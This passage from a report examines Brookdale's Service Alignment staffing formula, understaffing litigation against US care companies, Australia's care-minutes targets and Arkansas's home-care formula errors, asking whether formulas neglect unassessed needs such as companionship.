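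The cap also made the system lopsided. Suppose that, according to the formula, one home has five staff too many and another has five too few. If Brookdale follows the formula in both, its total staff doesn't change. If it cuts five from the first home but adds only two to the second, it employs three fewer people. A rule like this saves money even if the formula is right on average, and it corrects the formula's overestimates more fully than its underestimates.

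Managers who went over the formula's figure could face a correction plan and lose their bonuses, the Post reported. Several who objected to the system quit or lost their jobs, although the reports don't establish that their objections were the reason in each case. Such penalties turn an estimate into a target. A manager who adds a worker for a lonely or frightened resident risks these penalties, and the benefit to the resident doesn't appear in the figure head office checks. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about bonuses, from the section on optimisation, applies here to the manager instead of the care worker.

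Brookdale could also charge residents extra if they needed more time. The Post estimated that a monthly charge of $468 to $703 paid for about 14 minutes of care a day, or about seven hours a month at roughly $67 to $100 an hour. The charge presumably also has to cover supervision, training and other costs, so the gap between that rate and a care worker's pay isn't all profit. The estimate doesn't come from a Brookdale account of its costs.

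An extra charge could help if it paid for extra staff time, but under the reported cap it might not. A home could reassess ten residents, find that each needed more help and raise all their fees, but add at most two staff. The residents would then be paying more for their measured needs without getting the extra staff time.

A Florida complaint, *Runton v. Brookdale Senior Living* (2017), went further and accused Brookdale of a corporate policy of disregarding its assessments, and the service plans based on them, when it set staffing. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the complaint claimed that Brookdale instead staffed its homes to meet labour budgets and profit goals, and prohibited them from making their own staffing decisions. This seems to conflict with the Post's account that managers had to follow an algorithm. Both could be true if head office enforced the formula when it called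 for cuts, but enforced the budget when the formula called for more staff, which is how the reported cap would work.

In another suit, a shareholder, Brian Davis, alleged that executives, to meet financial targets, had caused the company to deliberately underestimate the data behind its staffing algorithms. Bonvissuto (2025), in *Brookdale to implement reforms, pay $1.9 million in attorney's fees*, reports that a judge halted the case because the investors had not first approached the board, so no court tested the claim. If the claim were true, the totals would have been low because somebody knowingly entered numbers that were too small, not because a designer overlooked something.

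### Brookdale's answer

Brookdale says local managers decide how many staff a home has. In its statement to the trade press, it described Service Alignment as "a resource to help guide community leaders on staffing decisions" and said those leaders had the "autonomy and discretion" to adjust staffing to residents' needs. It said the tool doesn't set maximum staffing levels or determine the cost of care. It also told the Post that the tool accounts for changes in residents' needs and for a building's layout, which would answer the complaints about lifts and separate buildings.

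The company also questioned the evidence, saying the Post's "handful of examples" left out relevant facts and didn't represent its work. It said that most of the staffing allegations came from proposed class actions by lawyers seeking fees, and that it had defended itself successfully up to then. It cited its recognition in *US News & World Report*'s 2023 ratings and its top rating among assisted living and memory care communities in J.D. Power's 2020 and 2022 satisfaction studies. Smith had told investors a decade earlier that Brookdale's staffing policies already exceeded anything state regulators were likely to require.

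The objection about examples is partly valid. Brookdale had 652 communities when the story appeared, and even 35 employees with first-hand knowledge could describe only a fraction of them. Reporters who investigate understaffing are also more likely to hear from people with grievances. The satisfaction ratings may instead understate the problem, because the average can be high even if care is bad in some homes, and because residents with severe dementia, whose care the formula was most likely to understaff, are among the least able to complete a survey.

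The Chicago building partly tests the claim about discretion, because it won an exception to the formula. A manager with full discretion over staffing wouldn't have needed one. The episode suggests that managers could appeal, and that an appeal could succeed if they could point to a concrete feature of the building that the standard figure didn't fit, such as a small lift. A manager who thought that residents were lonely would have had a much weaker case.

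Brookdale's statement that the tool sets no maximum is consistent with the reported cap, since executives could have imposed the cap separately. The claim that local leaders were free to adjust staffing is harder to reconcile with correction plans and lost bonuses. Managers may have been officially free to adjust staffing but reluctant to do it, or the penalties may have been common in some regions and rare in others. Internal staffing records from a large sample of homes would settle this by showing how often managers exceeded the formula and what happened to those who did.

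### Which harms can be traced to the algorithm

The reported results of short staffing include missed showers, uncleaned rooms and too little supervision of vulnerable residents. A low staffing figure makes all of these more likely, but so do unfilled vacancies, workers calling in sick and poor management on the day. According to Senior Housing News, the Post argued that algorithms make existing labour shortages worse, which is a weaker claim than that they cause them.

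The most serious case is the death of a resident in Jacksonville, Florida, in April 2021. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 716*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, she died after she fell and nobody attended to her for more than two hours. State investigators cited Brookdale for medical neglect in her care. The entry links her death to Service Alignment, but it relies on one report, the Post's story, and doesn't give the formula's figure for that shift.

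To trace a death like this to the algorithm, an investigator would need to know how many workers the formula called for, how many the manager scheduled, how many came to work, and what they were doing when she fell. If the formula called for four and only two came, the algorithm may have had little to do with it. If it called for two and both were busy with listed tasks at the other end of the building, the case against the algorithm would be much stronger. Even then, the investigator would have to judge whether a third worker would have found her in time.

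Expert testimony from a Californian lawsuit comes closer to a measurement. *Stiner v Brookdale Order re Class Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023) summarises the work of two experts for the residents, who studied the same six Brookdale homes. Cristina Flores, a nurse with a doctorate in health policy, compared the time needed each day for every service the residents were due with the staff time available. She concluded that all six homes were chronically understaffed. Dale Schroyer, a systems engineer, ran more than 1.3 million computer simulations of the homes, using their floor plans and care data, and found significant understaffing at each.

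Brookdale objected that a simple sum overstates the work, because staff can combine tasks and help several residents at once. The objection is fair, since a worker in a dining room can watch three residents eat, and counting each one separately would triple the time. The company also said that Schroyer had relied on unchecked assumptions and invalid data, and that Flores had retracted an opinion that Brookdale failed to allocate the task times it had itself found necessary. The judge allowed both experts' evidence at that stage and left its weight to be decided later.

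If Flores is right, the homes had too few staff even for the services on the list, so an omission from the list can't explain the shortage she calculated. The cause would have to be a low estimate of how long listed tasks take, a budget that overrode the estimate, or a failure to fill the roster. Unlisted work, such as comforting an upset resident, would add to that shortage. The two experts' conclusions, as the court summarises them, don't cover how much of the unlisted work went undone.

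### What Brookdale uses now

In April 2024, Brookdale still described Service Alignment in the present tense. The clearest later evidence of its methods covers only two homes in California, San Ramon and Scotts Valley. In a 2025 settlement, the company promised to base staffing there on the hours reasonably required for residents' care. RBGG's *Stiner v. Brookdale*, a page by the residents' lawyers, lists what Brookdale must consider in determining those hours: residents' assessments, the experience or education of the staff, their ability to do tasks in parallel, the physical layout, and the reasonable discretion of the home's director. Brookdale must also report to the lawyers on staffing at both homes for two years.

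These terms allow any program that meets them, including a revised Service Alignment. For the rest of the company, a separate shareholder settlement brought changes to corporate governance. Brookdale Senior Living's *Summary Notice of Proposed Derivative Settlement* (2025) says the changes should make the board more effective and responsive, but it doesn't mention a staffing formula. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether most Brookdale homes still use Service Alignment in 2026. At San Ramon and Scotts Valley, small lifts and separate buildings would now count as part of the layout, and time spent keeping a resident company would depend on her assessment or the director's discretion.

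## What has litigation over understaffing established?

Brookdale's promises about staffing at San Ramon and Scotts Valley resulted from a lawsuit by residents, and many other American care companies have faced similar suits. These cases have produced payments, outside monitors and disclosures, but very few findings of fact. Most end in settlements, and a settlement without an admission of fault neither confirms nor disproves the claims. What a case can establish also depends on what the plaintiffs have to prove.

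| Claim | What the plaintiffs have to prove | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promise | The company promised care and did not employ enough staff to provide it | Contracts, assessments, rosters |
| Hours below a legal minimum | Staff hours per resident fell below a set number | Payroll, number of residents |
| False reports or bills | The company reported or charged for care that it did not provide | Reports, bills, payroll |
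| Directors' breach of duty | Directors failed in their duties to the company | Board papers, public statements, the company's losses |

A need that nobody assessed is unlikely to appear in any of this evidence, so lawsuits probably address shortfalls that someone can count and seldom address unrecorded needs.

### Eight years of Stiner v. Brookdale

In July 2017, Patricia and Christopher Eidler, Stacia Stiner and two other people sued Brookdale in a federal court in California. They said Brookdale had promised to assess residents' needs and meet them, but employed too few staff to do it. They also accused the company of disability discrimination, partly because of the understaffing and partly because its buildings and vans were hard to use in a wheelchair.

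The judge, Haywood Gilliam, ruled in 2019 that the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) covers assisted living. According to McKnight's Senior Living, he wrote that staffing could be a disability issue because disabled residents cannot get help with toileting or hygiene without enough staff, whereas other residents "do not require staffing to receive these benefits". This reasoning could extend to any help that a disabled resident needs, but the missing services that residents listed were familiar care tasks, such as dressing, bathing, medication and housekeeping.

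The residents wanted to sue on behalf of everyone in Brookdale's 89 Californian homes, more than 5,000 people. They needed the judge to certify a class, which means allowing a few people to represent a large group in one case. He could do so only if the case raised questions that had the same answer for the whole group. If the group wanted damages, those shared questions also had to outweigh the individual ones. A case is often worth bringing only if the class is certified. The residents sought at least $9,000 each, or about $45 million in all, and few people would pay for expert simulations of a care home to recover $9,000.

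In *Eidler et al v. Brookdale Senior Living, Inc. et al* (2023), Judge Gilliam of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in March 2023 to certify either of the two classes whose claims depended on staffing. He certified one class, residents who used scooters or powered wheelchairs. They were challenging a written company policy that made them move to another seat before they could ride in Brookdale's vehicles. The policy applied to every home, so the court could judge its legality once for the whole class.

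One of these would have consisted of disabled residents who wanted Brookdale to employ more caregivers as a "reasonable modification" under the ADA. Gilliam ruled that deciding whether extra staff were reasonable and necessary required looking at how each home was staffed, what its workers did or failed to do, and how this affected each resident. The residents argued that the gap between workload and staff hours was so large that workers could not physically have delivered all the care. But Brookdale pointed out that, by the calculations of the residents' own expert, Cristina Flores, homes varied widely in whether they were short of staff and by how much. Gilliam agreed and concluded that the residents had not shown that the homes were similarly staffed.

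Gilliam also relied on evidence that the directors of individual homes kept some discretion over staffing. If Service Alignment, Brookdale's staffing formula, had controlled every roster, one ruling on the formula might have covered every home. Evidence that directors could depart from the formula helped Brookdale because it made it harder for residents to sue as a group. Gilliam was deciding only whether the residents could sue together, so his ruling doesn't establish how much discretion the directors had.

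The other class would have covered residents who said that Brookdale had misled them about staffing. Their lawyers could define the harm in several ways, each with a weakness. If the harm was care that residents didn't receive, the court would have to examine thousands of individual cases. If it was the risk of not receiving care, Gilliam read *TransUnion*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, as holding that exposure to a risk is not enough. The lawyers settled on a third definition, that every resident had overpaid from the start because nobody knew about the understaffing. This would have to be true both of a resident who bought one hour of care a week and of one who bought 80. Gilliam found no evidence for it. The residents' economist, Patrick Kennedy, had assumed the overpayment without, for instance, surveying consumers about what they would have paid if they had known.

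Kennedy's method for calculating damages would also have given unlisted needs zero weight. He proposed multiplying what residents had paid for care by the percentage of staff time that was missing. Dale Schroyer, the engineer who simulated six of the homes, had estimated their average daily shortfall at 41.5%. At that rate, a resident who had paid $1,000 for care would get $415 back. The shortfall counts only "line-item services", those on the residents' lists. Suppose a home had 58.5 staff hours for 100 hours of listed services, and its residents also needed 20 hours of company. Counting the company would raise the shortfall from 41.5% to 51%, but Kennedy's formula would leave it at 41.5%.

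Even for listed services, the 41.5% is a disputed estimate for six selected homes, and no court has adopted it as a finding.

### From understaffing to wheelchair access

After the ruling, the residents narrowed their case. In July 2024, Gilliam certified subclasses at the San Ramon, Scotts Valley and Brookhurst homes to seek changes to buildings that residents with mobility or vision disabilities found hard to use. According to McKnight's Senior Living, he again refused to let groups of residents seek damages together, and he rejected a subclass at a home in Hemet because too few people were affected. Bloomberg Law's *Nursing Homes Defeat Some Claims Over Accessibility Concerns* (2024) reported that in December he ruled for Brookdale on some of the remaining claims under the ADA and California's civil rights law.

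Gilliam approved a settlement in October 2025. According to the residents' lawyers, Rosen Bien Galvan & Grunfeld, Brookdale has five years to bring the common areas of the three homes up to federal accessibility standards and renovate some of the residents' units, for example by adding roll-in showers. The settlement also lets residents of any Brookdale home stay in their wheelchairs or scooters when they travel in the company's vehicles. The lawyers say it is probably the first settlement to require an assisted living facility to renovate under the ADA.

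The staffing terms are much narrower. They come from a separate agreement with the individual plaintiffs and apply only to San Ramon and Scotts Valley, two of about 40 homes Brookdale had in California by then. Besides its promise about how it will determine staff hours, Brookdale agreed to describe its staffing more openly to current and prospective residents there. Its staffing reports could show whether it keeps the promise about staff hours, but they go to the residents' lawyers, so families at other homes may learn little from them.

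The case began with a complaint about too few caregivers, but its largest gains concerned doors, showers and vans. One reason is that an inspector can check a doorway against a published standard, while no comparable standard sets how many caregivers a California assisted living home must have. The law may also have suited the access claims better, since a single order to change a building or a policy helps everyone who uses it.

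### Why a judge let the Sunrise residents sue together

Another federal judge in California had already reached the opposite result in a very similar case. Residents of Sunrise Senior Living's 43 California homes said that the company assessed their needs, charged them accordingly, and then didn't employ enough staff to provide the care. In *Heredia v. Sunrise Senior Living, LLC* (2021), the judge, who sat in the US District Court for the Central District of California, certified a class of people who had lived in the homes since June 2013 and were not bound to arbitrate their claims. An appeals court upheld her decision in August 2023, four months after Gilliam's ruling.

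Gordon and Vu (2023) explain the difference in *Class Action Staffing Claims Against Senior Living Communities*, written for the industry's trade association, where Gordon is general counsel. In the Sunrise case, every resident had signed an agreement that discussed the assessment process, and all were subject to the same allegedly deficient staffing model. The question of whether Sunrise's statements were likely to deceive an ordinary customer therefore had the same answer for all of them. There was also evidence that local staff had little freedom to change caregivers' hours.

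Sunrise said that its agreements contained no statements about staffing levels and that its managers had complete discretion. It also attacked Flores, an expert for the residents in both cases. She had based her estimates of how long tasks take partly on a study at her own six-resident homes, which are far smaller than Sunrise's. The judge treated these as factual disputes to be resolved later.

The two judges also differed on what counts as harm. The Sunrise residents argued that people pay for assisted living partly to avoid the risk of going without care, so a company that leaves them exposed to that risk has already harmed them. Gilliam doubted that exposure to the risk was enough after *TransUnion*. He noted that the appeal in the Sunrise case raised the same theory and might require him to reconsider. He decided not to wait for it because many of the Brookdale residents were very old.

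All the subclasses Gilliam later certified concerned disability access, so Gordon and Vu seem to overstate what happened next when they conclude that the appeal "effectively overruled" his refusal. The two cases also involved different evidence about how much freedom managers had, so a future judge could follow either, depending on how centrally a company sets its rosters.

Judges elsewhere have often refused to certify classes in understaffing cases. Gilliam cited three earlier refusals, in North Carolina, Colorado and New York, where judges found that staffing and its effects differed between homes or residents. Three weeks after his ruling, a judge in North Carolina refused to certify a class in a suit against a nursing home, the Citadel Salisbury (*Hooker et al v. The Citadel Salisbury LLC et al*, Justia, 2021). According to the US District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina,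 those residents wanted repayment of "the reasonable value of the staffing hours" they were entitled to but had not received.

Neither California judge decided whether a company had too few staff. Under the rulings, thousands of Sunrise residents could try to prove understaffing together, while Brookdale residents would have to prove it home by home or one at a time.

### The claim that Brookdale's software was wrong

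Two suits in a federal court in Tennessee, where Brookdale has its headquarters, more directly concerned how the company set staffing. In the first, *Bright v. Brookdale*, residents said the company had promised care based on their assessed needs and failed to provide it. Mealey's (2020) reported that in April 2020 a judge allowed claims including breach of contract to continue, but sent one resident's dispute to arbitration. At this stage a judge assumes the residents' account is true and decides whether it would support their claims, so the ruling isn't evidence for that account.

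Later that month, the sister of a former resident in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, filed the second suit. She had moved her brother out in 2018 because she thought the home had too few staff to look after him. McKnight's Senior Living reported that she hoped to represent more than 5,000 people who had lived in at least 56 North Carolina homes since April 2016. Her lawyers alleged that, to meet its budgets, Brookdale had embedded "flawed assumptions into its staffing software to underestimate required staffing levels". Brookdale said the complaint was "completely without merit". As far as public reports show, no court has since decided whether the software contained such assumptions.

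The North Carolina suit and the California ruling differ on how much control Brookdale's managers had over staffing. In North Carolina, the lawyers alleged that the director of a home could not change staffing without permission from several layers of head office. In California, Gilliam accepted evidence that directors had discretion. Each side had a reason to prefer its version, because a class action is easier when staffing is controlled centrally than when it is left to local directors. Staff time sheets could help settle the question by showing how closely the hours worked followed the software's figures, although hours below the figures might only mean that a home couldn't fill its shifts.

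A victory for the residents still might not establish that the software omitted any of their needs. The software could underestimate staffing by allowing 20 minutes for a shower that takes 40, or by not counting a resident's need for company at all. The allegation covers both errors, but a lawyer could prove the first with a stopwatch and Brookdale's own records. Proving the second would require showing that the residents needed company, that Brookdale had promised to provide it, and how many hours it would have taken.

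### Hours below a legal minimum

An understaffing case is much simpler in a state that sets a minimum number of staff hours, because nobody has to show what any resident needed. California requires nursing homes to provide at least 3.5 hours of direct care per resident per day, including 2.4 hours from certified nurse assistants. A home with 100 residents therefore breaks the rule if its staff work 340 hours in a day instead of the required 350, regardless of what care they left out.

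The state used this rule against Sweetwater Care, a chain of 17 nursing homes, which it sued in June 2025. Times of San Diego (2025) reported allegations that some residents had broken bones that staff didn't assess or treat for days, and that staff were slow to respond to falls. The central evidence was staffing data from 2021 to 2024, which, according to California Attorney General's *A Bitter Pill for Sweetwater Care* (2026), showed over 14,126 instances in which the homes fell below the minimum. If each instance is one home on one day, and the chain ran all 17 homes throughout, they fell short on about 57% of days. The true rate could be lower if the state counted a breach of each minimum separately.

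Sweetwater settled in July 2026 for $15 million, including $2.5 million for better staffing and a monitor to oversee all 17 homes for three years. The settlement comes to about $1,060 per instance. If an aide costs $30 an hour, an illustrative figure, a home that was more than 35 hours short on a given day saved more on wages than the chain later paid for that day. Thirty-five hours is a tenth of the hours required for a home with 100 residents.

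The case against Sweetwater ended in a final judgment that both sides had agreed to, and no judge found that the chain had broken the law. According to the California Attorney General's *Proposed Order Granting Entry of Stipulated Final Judgment*, a judge rejected Sweetwater's early objections to the complaint and heard arguments about an immediate order against the chain, but the two sides agreed to postpone his ruling while they negotiated.

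California did obtain an early order against another nursing home chain, Mariner Health Care, which it had accused of understaffing and inflating its ratings. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Welcomes Court Decision in Case Against Mariner Health* reports that a judge put all of the chain's California homes under a monitor before any trial. Such an order is provisional, so it isn't a final finding either. Mariner settled in March 2024, agreeing to further monitoring and to pay $2.25 million for the investigation. McKnight's Long-Term Care News reported that Mariner could owe another $15.5 million if it breaks the terms.

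A minimum number of staffing hours doesn't depend on an assessment, so a company can't lower it by leaving needs off a list. But a home that provides exactly 3.5 hours per resident meets the minimum even if nobody ever sits down to talk to a resident.

### False reports and false bills

The government can sue a company for misreporting its nursing hours without proving that the true hours were too low. California and several local prosecutors accused Brookdale of inflating the hours it reported to the federal government, which uses them in its public star ratings of nursing homes. They also said Brookdale had moved or discharged residents without the 30 days' notice the law requires. Brookdale settled for $3.25 million, according to Courthouse News' *Brookdale Senior Living Center settles California case over inflated ratings*. It denied liability and said the payment was no more than the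 cost of continuing to defend itself.

This case concerned what Brookdale told the government about its ten nursing homes in California. It is easily confused with the cases about Service Alignment, the staffing formula that drew complaints from the company's assisted living homes. A false figure for nursing hours would be serious, but it would not show that the formula had left anything out.

Michigan brought a more ambitious case in July 2026, when it sued the owner of nine nursing homes under the state's Medicaid False Claim Act. The act targets fraud against Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Jackson (2026), in *Michigan AG uses Medicaid fraud law to sue nursing home company*, calls this an unusual approach to staffing. The state argues that a home that bills for residents' care without employing the staff to provide it is charging for something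 it hasn't delivered. Erb (2026), in *Michigan nursing home chain got millions of dollars for woeful care*, reports that the homes received $111 million in public money, and that the state accuses the owner of moving nearly $22 million to related businesses while employees' pay cheques bounced. These are allegations in a case that has only just begun.

The approach could avoid some of the difficulties in *Stiner*, since the state is suing over its own money and doesn't need to certify a class of residents. The state will presumably still have to identify care that the homes billed for and failed to provide. Erb's outlet, Bridge Michigan, had investigated the state's nursing homes the year before and found that chronic understaffing at many of them led to loneliness, pain and sometimes preventable deaths. Reporters could include loneliness by talking to people about it, but a fraud case can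 address it only if company was part of the care that the state paid for.

In a similar Massachusetts settlement that month, Bear Mountain Healthcare agreed to pay $2.75 million to resolve allegations that it knowingly understaffed its nursing homes, according to the Attorney General's *AG Campbell Secures $2.75 Million Settlement With Nursing Home Ownership Group* (2026).

### Directors and their duty to the company

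The shareholder suit over Brookdale's staffing concerned whether its leaders had harmed the company. It was a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues directors or executives on the company's behalf. Such suits often allege a failure to supervise the business, but the allegations against Brookdale's leaders went further. Brookdale Senior Living's notice to shareholders summarises claims that they had caused the understaffing, misled investors about it and accepted excessive pay while it continued. They denied wrongdoing.

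A judge approved the settlement in July 2025 (Ruscoe, 2025, *Brookdale's $1.9M Deal Ends Investor Suit On Understaffing*). The settlement included the changes to corporate governance and $1.9 million in fees and expenses for the investor's lawyers. It included no payment to residents, which is normal in a suit about harm to a company.

For the same reason, this is the most indirect way for a resident's unmet need to reach a court. Residents' loneliness, even if the company's staffing caused it, would matter to the case only if it cost Brookdale something, for example because families moved their relatives out or sued. A better board might ask more questions about care, but the settlement doesn't make it likely that anyone will ask about needs the company never assessed.

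### What settlements require of a staffing tool

Some settlements of residents' suits have set rules for calculating staffing. Gordon and Vu describe one court order, agreed to by a national assisted living company, that required total care hours to be at least 20% higher than the time its software had assessed. The extra time was for work that isn't assessed care, such as charting and talking to colleagues, residents and families. On Oregon's example shift, this rule would require 44.08 hours, or six workers. More than seven of those hours would be for this work, compared with the 46 minutes that rounding leaves.

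This is the clearest case of a lawsuit protecting time for work that no assessment lists. The order also counted the hours that staff actually worked, so unfilled shifts didn't count. But it compared hours over two weeks, so a well-staffed Monday could make up for a badly staffed Saturday, and the company's own software still determined the assessed minutes. If the software allowed ten fewer minutes for a shower, the home would have to provide twelve fewer minutes of staff time, because the 20% would shrink too.

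The same order required enough staff to support memory care residents' "physical, social, emotional, safety and health care needs". It covered social needs only if they were "identified in" the resident's current assessment. A resident whose assessment had no question about company would have gained nothing from this clause, though she might have benefited from the 20%.

Another agreed order required a company to stop implying to customers that assessments alone determine staffing, and to state in its contracts that it does not guarantee any resident a specific number of minutes of care. Customers are better informed, but the company can comply without hiring more staff. The contract statement may also make it harder for later residents to argue that the company broke a promise. Gordon and Vu advise operators to keep a demonstrable link between assessments and staffing but not to claim that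 staffing is sufficient or precisely matches each resident's needs.

### Has any court ruled on what a formula left out?

None of the rulings in these cases decides whether a staffing formula wrongly omitted a need. The experts in *Stiner* measured listed services, the Sunrise residents complained about needs that the company had assessed, and the state cases depended on hours, reports and bills. The record therefore fits well with the proposition that lawsuits address countable shortfalls and seldom address unrecorded needs. However, these are only some of the many suits over understaffing, and most of them settled before a court could fully examine the evidence.

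The lawyers' choice of cases may explain part of the pattern. They need damages they can calculate, so they have little reason to bring a claim about loneliness even if a court would hear it. The contracts also limit what they can claim. Brookdale's contracts listed monthly prices for individual services, from $0 for a service the resident didn't need to $2,595 for dressing two or more wounds. A resident can point to a price and say she paid for care she never received, but if company isn't on the price list, it is much harder to show that she paid for it.

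Suits over individual injuries are the main exception. Gordon and Vu note that the argument that staffing was unrelated to residents' needs works well in these suits but badly in class actions. If a resident falls and lies on the floor for two hours, her lawyer doesn't need to find "help after a fall" on the company's list, because the injury is evidence that she needed help. A court can therefore deal with an unlisted need once it has led to a fracture or a death. A resident who spends a year alone in her room may suffer as much, but she has no physical injury to present as evidence.

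Promise cases may even discourage companies from recording more needs. Suppose a home staffs the Oregon example shift with five workers, who supply 37.5 hours for 36.73 hours of assessed care. A lawyer comparing the two figures will find no shortfall. If the home then starts assessing residents' need for companionship and records half an hour each for ten residents, assessed care rises to 41.73 hours. The same five workers now fall 4.23 hours short, or about 10%, and a lawyer can use the home's own records to prove it. The home would have been safer in court without the new assessment, even though its residents are no worse off.

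## Do other ways of rationing care show the same neglect?

Court records contain little about unlisted needs because nobody counted the hours staff spent on them. The Australian government does count some of this time. Since 2022, aged-care providers have had to report the time residents get from nurses and care workers and, separately, from physiotherapists and activities staff. Only the nurses' and care workers' time goes towards a legal target, so anyone can check what happened to the rest as homes worked to meet it. These reports are the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of the theory.

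### Australia's care minutes

From October 2023, Australian aged care homes had to provide a sector-wide average of 200 "care minutes" per resident per day, including 40 from a registered nurse. The figures rose to 215 and 44 a year later. Each home has its own target based on its residents' assessed needs. Only registered nurses, enrolled nurses (who have less training) and personal care workers can supply the minutes. Time with allied health professionals, such as physiotherapists and podiatrists, does not count, nor does time with lifestyle officers, who organise leisure activities. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Quarterly Financial Snapshot Aged Care Sector* (2023) states this exclusion, but calls the excluded time an important part of residents' care and support.

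The table gives median minutes per resident per day from the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Quarterly Financial Snapshot of the Aged Care Sector* (2023), which covers July to September 2022, and from later snapshots. The first leisure figure and all figures for April to June 2024 were calculated by subtracting the changes reported in later snapshots.

| Quarter | Allied health | Leisure staff | Registered nurses | Care workers |
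|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 33.3 | 136.5 |
| October–December 2022 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 34.3 | 138.4 |
| July–September 2023 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 39.1 | 147.5 |
| April–June 2024 | 4.2 | 7.5 | 41.2 | 152.5 |
| April–June 2025 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 | 161.5 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 45.2 | 163.8 |

In the year before the targets became mandatory, allied health time fell by about a quarter and leisure time by almost a fifth, while nurses' and care workers' time rose. After October 2023, allied health time stayed at about four minutes and leisure time eventually recovered about half of what it had lost, even though care workers' time rose by another 16 minutes.

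Gibson and Isbel (2024), in *Reform and reverberation*, analysed the four quarters to June 2023 and argued that requiring minutes of nursing and personal care, but none of allied health, creates a "perverse incentive" to cut allied health. Their data end before the requirement began, so their argument depends on homes having acted before it took effect. Homes may have done so, since the first snapshot already gave the date and size of the targets.

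A strong rival explanation is that the government also changed how it pays for care on 1 October 2022. According to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Quarterly Financial Snapshot* (2024), the old funding model paid specifically for certain types of allied health care and the new one does not. About three quarters of the year's fall in allied health came in the first quarter under the new model, when average care minutes rose by only two. Physiotherapy fell by about a minute a day over the year, but podiatry, dietetics and speech pathology all rose slightly. If homes had been cutting whatever care the target left out, these small services should have shrunk too.

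The lost payments don't so easily explain why leisure time fell by 1.2 minutes in the same quarter, or why time from care management staff, which the target also leaves out, fell by 0.7 minutes. The coming target may have caused these falls. But the department warned that providers were new to this kind of reporting, particularly for allied health, and said the data should improve. If a worker split her day between activities and personal care, and her home started recording all her hours as personal care, the data would show the same pattern even though residents received as much time as before.

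Allied health time had probably been shrinking before either reform. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry into aged care, put the average at eight minutes a day. *Current state of allied health for aged care residents even worse* (2022), published by Allied Health Professions Australia, reports that it had fallen to 5.3 minutes by June 2022. That organisation represents the professions concerned. The two averages may not be strictly comparable with each other or with the later medians.

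The biggest proportional loss after October 2023 was in enrolled nurses' time, which the target does count. It fell by 21%, from 12.7 minutes to 10.0. A minute from an enrolled nurse counts the same towards the total as a minute from a care worker, but an enrolled nurse's typical hourly pay is about 14% higher, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Quarterly Financial Snapshot Aged Care Sector* (2026). A home trying to reach its total cheaply would therefore hire care workers. Shortages of enrolled nurses could also explain the fall, but a measure with the wrong weights would produce the same result, even though none of the weights is zero.

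The theorem about optimising a partial measure predicts that uncounted care will eventually fall to its lowest possible level, but four minutes is not zero. One reason may be that homes must still make allied health services available to residents who need them. Another is that government care funding grew by 14.6% in the year to early 2026, so many homes could add care workers without dismissing the physiotherapist. The pressure to meet the targets was also moderate. According to the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Sector performance report for July to October 2025*, only 32% of homes met both targets in late 2023. About 64% did in early 2026.

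The pressure has since increased. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Quarterly Financial Snapshot* (2025) explains that the care minutes that homes deliver from October 2025 affect their funding, and the 2026 snapshot says this applies only to non-specialised metropolitan homes. The sector's average profit margin also fell from 4.3% to 2.2% in a year. Even so, allied health and leisure time were both slightly higher in early 2026 than a year earlier. If both fall in metropolitan homes over the next few years but hold steady elsewhere, that will be much better evidence for the theory than the 2022 drop.

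Residents' health does not clearly reflect the lost physiotherapy time. Egan (2026), in *Latest QI data reveals shift in residential aged care*, reports that between 2021 and early 2026, falls with major injuries became less common and more residents rated their quality of life as good or excellent, but emergency department visits rose. Physiotherapy might affect residents' ability to do daily tasks, and the share whose ability declined did not change significantly. These are national trends, and the extra nursing could have hidden some harm from the lost physiotherapy.

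The government has since started tracking the uncounted staff more closely. According to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Introduction of 3 new staffing quality indicators webinar questions and answers* (2025), providers and residents had warned that a separate rule requiring a registered nurse on site at all hours could lead homes to cut enrolled nurses, allied health and lifestyle officers. Homes must now report figures for all three every quarter. But GEN Aged Care Data's *Quality in aged care* (2026) explains that the staffing score in the government's public star ratings still counts only nurses and care workers, and that the quality measures score uses five other indicators. A home that halved its physiotherapy would have to report the cut, but would lose stars only if residents complained in the annual survey, inspectors objected or some other measure got worse.

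Australia's target therefore gives strictly zero weight to the care it leaves out, but the evidence that it reduced that care is weak. The stable figures don't mean that residents get enough allied health care. InSight+ (2025) notes that two Canadian provinces have set standards of 22 to 24 minutes a day.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas and Idaho used formulas to set how much help each disabled person could have at home. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas judged how many hours of help with tasks such as dressing and bathing each person needed. About 8,800 people were in the state's programme, ARChoices, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). In January 2016, the state began using a method called Resource Utilization Groups, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* describes. An assessor asked each person a long list of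 questions. Software used some of the answers to place the person in a group, and the group determined the hours.

Even when it works as intended, a method that allocates care time by group has the same limitation as the levels in the Safer Nursing Care Tool, because a person gets more time for a need only if that need moves them into another group. A nurse could have allowed for needs that don't change the person's group.

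Many people lost hours of care. *ARChoices*, a guide by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who challenged the system, describes about 100 people who came to them for help. Most had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost 20% to 60% of those hours. These figures don't show the average effect, because people whose hours had gone up had no reason to see a lawyer. The guide criticizes the state for not releasing data on who gained and who lost. In one lawsuit, disabled residents alleged that their hours had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

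Neither the people who lost hours nor the officials in charge could easily tell why. The formula was 16 pages long, and the official who ran the responsible division testified that he did not understand it. The errors came to light in court, as Colin Lecher described in The Verge in 2018. During the case, Brant Fries, an academic who had helped develop the method, worked by hand through the assessment of one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. A lawyer for the state then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation for her.

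Lecher reported that the software company had installed a version of the formula that did not account for problems caused by diabetes. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, usually too few. In another case, an assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee.

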